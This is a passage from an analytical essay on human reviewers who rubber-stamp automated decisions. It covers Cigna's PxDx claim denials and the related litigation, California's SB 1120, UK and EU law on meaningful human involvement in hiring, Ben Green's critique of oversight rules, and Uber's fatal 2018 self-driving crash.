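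A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months (40 eight-hour days). The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed to complete 300,000 reviews in that time at different speeds.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | 31 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 63 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

The assumed five minutes is close to what Cigna allowed for other reviews. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, examined the company's internal dashboards from early 2022. These listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization (a request to approve treatment in advance) and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna shared the dashboard with more than 70 doctors. Reviewing the PxDx claims at five minutes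 each would have required about that many additional doctors.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. He is surely right about the hiring. But if a proper review costs more than the bill, an insurer can skip the review and pay the bill, as Cigna used to. The objection is that paying for useless tests makes insurance more expensive for everyone. States that require a doctor to review denials but not payments have in effect accepted that cost.

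According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had almost nothing to look at, and two of them complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. Automation bias, complacency and the vigilance decrement don't explain this failure, and training and rest breaks can't fix a review that the employer designed as a rubber stamp.

Doctors who did look closely could get into trouble for it. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for over 15 years, handled ordinary reviews in which nurses had recommended a denial. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she kept finding mistakes in the files. In one, a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient had a hip injury. In 2020 Cigna told her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal.

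The reporters worked out that the score was probably the number of cases multiplied by the time allotted to each, divided by the hours worked. By that formula, a doctor who decides 60 prior authorizations in an eight-hour day scores 50%, and would have to decide 84 to reach 70%. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate, described Day as a disgruntled former employee, and said its doctors are not allowed to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. If Day is right, Cigna's doctors lacked authority to refuse, meaning the real power to say no without being penalized for lost time, even when they had a file to read.

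### What Cigna says about PxDx

In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)" that speeds up payments to doctors. On its fact page, Cigna says the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill patients for denied claims. A doctor's office that used the wrong diagnosis code can resubmit the claim.

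Cigna has kept to this description in court. In its formal answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) denied that the system is an "algorithm" but admitted that it used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the usual sense of the word, a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output. But the label matters little, because an insurer that promises a doctor's decision breaks that promise whether it uses a lookup table or a neural network instead.

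Cigna also points out that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it processes. If the same share applied in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims. The payment rate helps show whether PxDx is a useful way to pay bills, but doctors took no part in those payments. The dispute is over the other 6% of claims, which Cigna says its medical directors review.

Cigna's better argument is that the medical judgment went into making the list. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of the lawsuit filed, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. The lawyers argued that the directors could do this efficiently because the policies already reflected published research. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did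 not offer another.

If specialists have settled which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test (Cigna lists more than 200), a second doctor who rereads the policy for every claim may add very little. An insurer could not make the same argument for an AI agent that reasons afresh about each patient, because nobody has checked its reasoning in advance. Even with a list, though, a large part of the doctor's job is to find patients whose circumstances the list's writers did not foresee. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that state law requires reviewers to be objective and flexible, and that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

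### Judge Drozd's ruling

Patients sued Cigna, but none of its doctors, in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Most of the argument concerns the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs the benefits that private employers provide. ERISA overrides most state-law suits over how an insurer processed a claim under an employer's plan, so an ordinary negligence suit was always unlikely to succeed.

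The six plaintiffs claimed that Cigna owed them the benefits it had denied and had breached its fiduciary duty, which is the duty to run a plan in its members' interests and according to the plan's terms. They also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could continue.

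| Plaintiffs | Denied benefits | Fiduciary duty | Unfair competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed |

All the plaintiffs lost the benefits claim because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered their treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but that policy is a guideline for deciding claims, not the plan itself. Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow lost their other two claims because a Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had played no part in their denials, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Rentsch had waited too long to bring the state claim.

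In their fiduciary duty claim, the plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that the complaint described doctors using the system, so a medical director had decided. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that the test most favourable to Cigna applied. Under that test, a court rejects an administrator's reading of a plan only if it is an abuse of discretion, for instance because it conflicts with the plan's plain language. He held that Cigna's reading failed even this test, because the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

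Drozd took the same view of a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly "cannot even provide oversight" of the software. Cigna argued that ERISA overrides the state claim. Drozd disagreed, because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. He reasoned that this statute does so because it prevents Californians from buying a cheaper policy under which someone other than a clinician makes that decision.

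Drozd was ruling on the pleadings, so he took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asked whether they would amount to a legal wrong. He did not decide the merits, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes. Nobody has yet proved in court that the reviews took 1.2 seconds or that the doctors opened no files.

The ruling also rests on the wording of the plans and on benefits law. Drozd did not ask what a reasonable insurer would have done, or weigh the cost of more doctors against the harm they would prevent. This helps the plaintiffs because a negligence claim would require them to show that a careful review would have changed the result. Their fiduciary claim went ahead even though they had not shown that their plans covered the treatment. But they may get less if they win, since the only remedy Drozd expressly approved for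 this claim was an injunction ordering Cigna to change its process.

Other companies that tell customers a qualified person makes the decisions may have to show that one did, however accurate their software is. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict tool rely on similar plan wording. An employer whose developers approve an agent's commands has usually made no such promise, so *Kisting-Leung* adds little to a negligence claim against it. An insurer could try to avoid such claims by rewriting its plans to say that software applies the coverage policy, but in California the statute would still be an obstacle.

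By August 2026 only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs, so Dababneh should be the only one left with the California claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Arguments on certification would run into March 2027, and the court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

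A related Connecticut case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, seeks to cover everyone in the country whose claims went through PxDx, according to Healthcare Dive. Cigna called it a baseless "copycat suit" and said that PxDx had not been used to review the claim in question. In March 2024 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The case was still going in August 2026, and the lawyers in the two suits had agreed to question each Cigna witness only once for both. Their testimony should show what the doctors saw on their screens, which matters more than exactly how many seconds they spent on each claim.

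### What SB 1120 requires of the reviewer

California has since tightened the statute that Drozd applied. Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* explains that the amending law, SB 1120, took effect on January 1, 2025, so it does not cover the earlier denials in *Kisting-Leung*. The old statute specified who could deny a claim, and the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) adds requirements for how that person decides. A licensed clinician must decide medical necessity "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds.

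SB 1120 applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and covers retrospective reviews, so it would not help Cigna to object to the word "algorithm" or to point out that PxDx is used after treatment. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a file has plainly not considered anyone's individual circumstances. Cigna says its doctors check the codes, the policy and some basic information. Whether that would satisfy the law is less clear, because Cigna's lawyers could cite the words "as applicable" to argue that reviewing a claim for a simple test requires no clinical history.

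SB 1120 sets a standard for what the clinician reviews, but hardly any for how well they review it. It sets no minimum time, maximum caseload or acceptable rate of wrongful denials, so a doctor who spends thirty seconds on a summary of the patient's history might satisfy it. Under UK data law, by comparison, it matters whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful. SB 1120 requires California insurers to review their software periodically to "maximize accuracy and reliability", but has no equivalent requirement for their doctors. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called the law "both prescriptive and vague", which seems fair.

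Regulators have some ways to ask insurers for more. Insurers must assess their own compliance as part of quality assurance, including "measurements of performance", and the state can inspect their tools and fine them for each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. A regulator could use the quality-assurance duty to press insurers to plant a few plainly wrong denials in each doctor's queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. It could also press them to report how many of these denials the doctors stop.

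The law doesn't apply to many workers' health plans. Large employers often pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. ERISA generally shields these self-funded plans from state insurance laws, so members have to rely on the terms of their plan documents about who decides claims.

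## Hiring managers, AI scores and the legal test of human involvement

British law has a direct test for the kind of approval that Cigna's doctors gave. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and a click without any thought behind it does not count as such involvement. The new rule took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Less than two months later, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its findings on how employers use automated tools to choose whom to hire.

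### What employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers, gathered between March 2025 and January 2026. Typically, applicants answer written questions, play a behavioural game or record an interview. Software turns the results into a "fit" score, weighted towards traits the employer wants, such as adaptability. A hiring manager then looks at the scores on a dashboard and picks who goes through to the next stage.

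Most of the employers believed that this last step made the manager the decision-maker and the software only an aid. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, concludes that these employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications seemed unlikely to open the files of low scorers. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

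The report doesn't count how many employers got this wrong. Its summary concludes that "many" employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, while the ICO's *Key findings* says only that "some may" have misjudged their tools. The employers volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them or look at what happened to the applicants. Volunteers are probably more careful about data law than the average firm, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated their rejections entirely. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the time the report came out.

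### Green, amber and red candidates

The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

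Most of the work in this kind of recruitment is rejecting people. Another of the ICO's examples is a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee and graduate jobs. The ICO found that efficiency and real human involvement conflicted most when employers turned people down. This makes sense, because employers buy the tool to avoid reading the files of people they will reject.

Mistakes about candidates marked red also stay hidden. The manager finds out at the interview if the tool has marked a weak candidate green, but learns nothing when a strong candidate marked red takes a job elsewhere. The tool then looks more accurate than it is, and the manager has even less reason to open the next red file. Employers told the ICO that the tools had brought them better finalists and staff who stayed longer, but both benefits concern only people the software let through.

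An employer could measure the errors by mixing a random sample of red applications in with the greens and hiding the scores. The number of reds that managers want to interview would show how many good candidates the firm is rejecting. This is like planting dangerous commands among safe ones, and it requires little more than the managers' time.

Even without scores, a manager with thousands of CVs will skim most of them and may leave some unopened. Article 22A doesn't address this, because a human still makes the decision, however carelessly. The ICO accepts that automation can make hiring faster and more consistent. The legal test establishes only whether a person took part in the decision. A candidate whom the software scores red may fare no better if a manager reads their file for five minutes than if the software rejects them.

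Cigna argued that its doctors had exercised their medical judgment when they wrote the list behind its software. The ICO rejects the same argument in recruitment. Managers and psychologists often help design a scoring model, but they do so long before any particular candidate applies, so they cannot change what happens to that candidate.

The legal test has a gap, because the ICO does not regard applying a fixed rule as making a decision. Employers ask "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software that filters people out on a yes or no answer is only applying a rule that a human has already set. A British insurer with a system like Cigna's could argue that matching one code against another is also just applying a rule. The argument might fail, since judging whether a medical test was necessary involves more than checking for a work permit, but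 if it succeeded, a firm could escape the legal test by using cruder software.

### What makes involvement meaningful

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM. It lists what a person should do or have for the involvement to be meaningful:

- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can still affect the outcome;
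- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to meet these conditions for every decision about an applicant. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other applicants with no human involvement. The person must be involved before the employer applies the decision, so a manager who reviews rejections after the emails have gone out is too late. The employer should also keep a record of what the person did.

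The pharmacist from the first section, who approved a tenfold overdose in four seconds, would meet most of these conditions, having the training and authority to stop the order and software that took no action until the pharmacist responded. The approval fails because the pharmacist paid no attention to the relevant facts. The manager in the ICO's example fails in the same way, having learned the right procedure but skipped it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the draft puts more weight than before on the reviewer's training. Lack of training was not this manager's problem, however, and experiments are needed to show whether training makes reviewers catch more errors.

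Like California's SB 1120, the conditions set no maximum caseload or minimum review time, although a reviewer who works too fast cannot attend to the relevant facts. They also don't define what authority means in a workplace. The ICO was more specific in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system. Debby Day, the Cigna doctor whose bosses scored her on productivity, had formal authority but would have failed the ICO's version of the test.

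In 2019 the ICO also wanted firms to watch for reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are approving blindly, just as it did not with permission prompts.

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making is still a draft. The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and the ICO's *Technology*, a page that lists guidance in preparation, gives "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version. The ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming" on November 13. Regulations described in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will follow the guidance.

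The code may deal with AI agents more directly than the recruitment report, which is about scoring tools. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO asked for evidence on agent security, logging and who counts as the controller, the organization legally responsible for how it uses personal data. Article 22A is already binding. Ministers can make regulations that declare whether certain kinds of human involvement are meaningful, so a later government could loosen the test without a new Act.

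### Why firms gain by claiming a reviewer

Until February 2026, UK law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions. Parliament then replaced most of that prohibition with safeguards, keeping tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer may now let software reject applicants on its own, but the employer must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved from the start.

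The employer therefore has a choice, as the ICO puts it, between real involvement and the safeguards. Claiming involvement without providing it takes less time than either. If an employer's tool marks 9,000 of 10,000 applicants red, reading each red file for five minutes takes 750 hours. If the firm admits that the software decides, and 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a person to look again (the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal), reviewing those 450 files for 20 minutes each takes 150 hours. A manager who clicks "reject" every four seconds gets through all 9,000 in ten hours, and the firm assumes that, because a person clicked, no applicant is entitled to a second look.

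The red candidate then gets neither a real review at the start nor the right to ask for one later. The ICO feared this because its evidence showed that employers who believed they were not making automated decisions had not put the safeguards in place, although many could build on their ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

The new law somewhat weakens the incentive to hide automation. Under the old rules, a firm that admitted its decisions were automated might have been admitting to something illegal. Now it is mostly agreeing to send out explanations and answer complaints, which in the example above takes a fifth of the time needed to read every file. Whether firms admit to automation depends on how likely they think the ICO is to check their logs. Since one recruitment round can contain both real reviews and rubber stamps, a firm that can't tell which applicants got which is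 safest giving all of them the safeguards.

Calling a system "decision support" can make automated decision-making look rarer than it is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many firms call their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decisions are rare because a person is usually still involved. But the recruitment report, published alongside the same draft guidance, found that employers applied that label to systems with no meaningful human involvement. The 1% figure is self-reported, as is the assessment's figure that 84% of organizations using AI check its outputs.

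A rejected applicant could rarely sue in negligence, because English courts seldom award damages for lost earnings to someone who had no prior relationship with the defendant. She would instead claim under data protection or discrimination law, usually against the employer. The ICO stresses that an organization cannot hand its responsibility to an AI agent. The hiring manager is therefore unlikely to end up in a moral crumple zone, unlike the operators in the accidents that Elish studied. Rubber-stamping harms the applicant, who usually has no way of knowing that it happened.

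### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU kept the prohibition that Britain dropped. Article 22 of its GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Firms in the EU have a stronger reason than British firms to add a person and so avoid Article 22, because such a decision is illegal unless an exception applies.

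In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited a scoring company's ability to argue that its customer makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, had scored a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only an outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

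The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would be answerable for the score. The agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The reasoning fits red candidates well. If a red mark leads to rejection in almost every case, the employer draws strongly on it, and the manager's click afterwards doesn't change that. The reasoning applies less clearly to amber candidates, because the Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. The ruling is most useful where one company produces the score and another makes the decision. If a recruitment vendor only processes data on the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible in any case. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, since it came after Brexit.

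Firms have reason to take Article 22 seriously. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software suspend drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

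The authority considered those decisions fully automated, so the fine gives little guidance on how much a person has to do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with that question in 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber over the loss of their accounts. It considered the human involvement that Uber pointed to little more than symbolic.

The EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced on November 11, 2026 that its joint enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in hiring, including AI tools that screen candidates. National authorities can choose whether to take part.

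### Reviewers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software by its purpose. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is "high-risk", and the resulting duties apply whether or not a person makes the final choice. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to a summary by Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, human involvement does not affect the classification under these guidelines because it cannot change what the system is for.

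Providers can still try to rely on an exception for systems that only do preparatory work. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system that points a reviewer to relevant data could qualify, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation could not, because it plays a "decisive role". A fit score is clearly an evaluation. The guidelines also treat several AI systems or agents that jointly shape a decision as a single system, so a vendor could not qualify by splitting the scoring and the ranking between two agents.

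Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

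Naming automation bias in a statute is progress, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy, as the survey of programmers by Wu and colleagues suggested. Article 26 may be stronger, because a regulator could read "support" to include enough time for oversight. But the article leaves deployers free to organize their own resources, so an employer can argue that it may decide how many managers to assign.

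These duties do not apply to hiring tools yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027. According to the law firm COBALT, a system already on the market on the new date will come under the requirements only if its design changes substantially afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to sell their scoring tools before the deadline and avoid substantial design changes after it. The same regulation also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they need only take measures to support it.

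| | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | EU GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a hiring tool under the rules | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | The tool's intended purpose |
| Starting point | Allowed with safeguards, with limits on sensitive data | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed if provider and deployer meet their duties |
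| Effect of adding a real reviewer | Takes the decision outside the rules | Usually the same, unless the score already counts as the decision | None; the duties remain |
| Applies from | February 5, 2026 | May 25, 2018 | December 2, 2027 |

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these policies require. In the studies he reviews, people often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not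 reliably help.

He also concludes that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a flawed system look acceptable. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret and nobody in the courtroom could examine it. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score.

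The rule also shifts responsibility to the official who has the final say. The agency that bought the system and the company that built it can both blame that official, who chose neither the system nor the workload. This is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in this case backed by statute.

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for a given decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

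The best reply is that people sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, and that taking people out of the decision would make things worse. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores, and the staff did not know which. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Similarly, Michigan's fraud system was wrong far more often when no person took part.

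The reply is strongest where reviewers know something the software doesn't. Hotline staff had information from the call and the family's records, so they could notice an odd score, whereas a manager who glances at a red mark has nothing to compare it with. Green is therefore largely right about the candidates marked red, but the Pennsylvania study gives a reason to keep reviewers whose jobs resemble those of the hotline staff. The study doesn't defeat his proposal, because it is the kind of evidence he would require an agency to produce.

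His proposal is harder to apply to private employers. Voters have no say in which recruitment software a supermarket buys, and few people would want them to. Data protection law contains a modest version of his first step. Before starting high-risk processing, a firm must complete a data protection impact assessment, which explains why the processing is necessary and how the firm will reduce the risks. The firm could also use the assessment to report how many good candidates its managers select from those the software rated red.

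But firms can rubber-stamp their assessments too. The ICO found that some of its volunteers had not completed a full assessment before they started, and that many of the assessments it saw fell short of the legal minimum. Firms do not normally have to publish their assessments, and they need to consult the ICO in advance only if they cannot reduce a high risk. Without an outside reader, Green's first step would depend on the same employers who thought their managers were making the decisions.

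## The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in a self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. She was charged with negligent homicide, whereas a hiring manager who approves a bad rejection without scrutiny is unlikely to face any personal penalty. Uber, which had built the driving system and employed Vasquez, faced no criminal charge.

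The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It drove itself around a fixed route, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

### The last six seconds

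Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street with working streetlights but no crosswalk at that point. The car approached at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
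| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and held back from braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when she took the wheel | Began to steer left |

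The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the classification changed, so it treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had deliberately limited the car's reactions in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking above a set limit, the software waited one second in case the danger was a false alarm or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this second began. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the crash, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

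The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

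Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but her account did not match the tablet's data. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

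### One operator and an unwatched camera

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried a driver who watched the road and a colleague who noted the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The Board found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention.

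If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34 squared). The second person also had to take notes, so the real gain was uncertain. But having a colleague in the next seat would deter most people from watching a television show at work for forty minutes.

Uber banned phones and had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber fired nine of them. The Board found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Her record contained no reprimands, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

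Better checks would have taken little effort. If Vasquez looked down for 34% of a typical shift, a supervisor who checked five random moments of the recording would have had about an 87% chance of seeing her look down at least once. A single downward glance would not have proved she was distracted, because she had a tablet to use, but it would have been a reason to watch more of the recording.

The NTSB said that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. They become worse at it as failures become rarer, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber told operators to keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, hoping this would keep them alert. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. In a separate statement, the Board's vice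 chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused Uber of complacency because it had dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. US courts generally don't let a claimant use later improvements to prove negligence, since that would discourage companies from making them. But courts can allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

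### Probable cause and the prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It attributed three contributing failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture": inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate safeguards against complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

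The Board does not assign fault, so its finding is not a verdict against Vasquez. Federal law also bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The Board does not say how much each failure contributed, so calling one the probable cause and another a contributing factor doesn't establish how much blame either party deserves.

In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, the prosecutor handling the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported. The prosecutor, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, was handling it for neighbouring Maricopa County. She wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

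Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour. She had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies.

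Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) quotes the Maricopa County Attorney, Rachel Mitchell: "Getting behind the wheel of a car is a serious responsibility." She believes this applies whatever technology the car has. But staying alert is harder with nothing to do. An ordinary driver has to steer, which is a constant reason to look up, while Vasquez had not touched the controls for 19 minutes.

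### How much of the blame was hers

The case against Vasquez is strong. Her main job was to watch the road. Uber's training covered its phone ban and included exercises on looking out for jaywalkers. She put the phone in place before leaving the garage, so boredom during the trip doesn't explain why it was there. Research on vigilance may excuse someone whose mind wanders despite their efforts, but it is a poor excuse for watching a television show. She also had a clear view of the road and could take over instantly by braking or steering, so her control was real. This makes her a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them.

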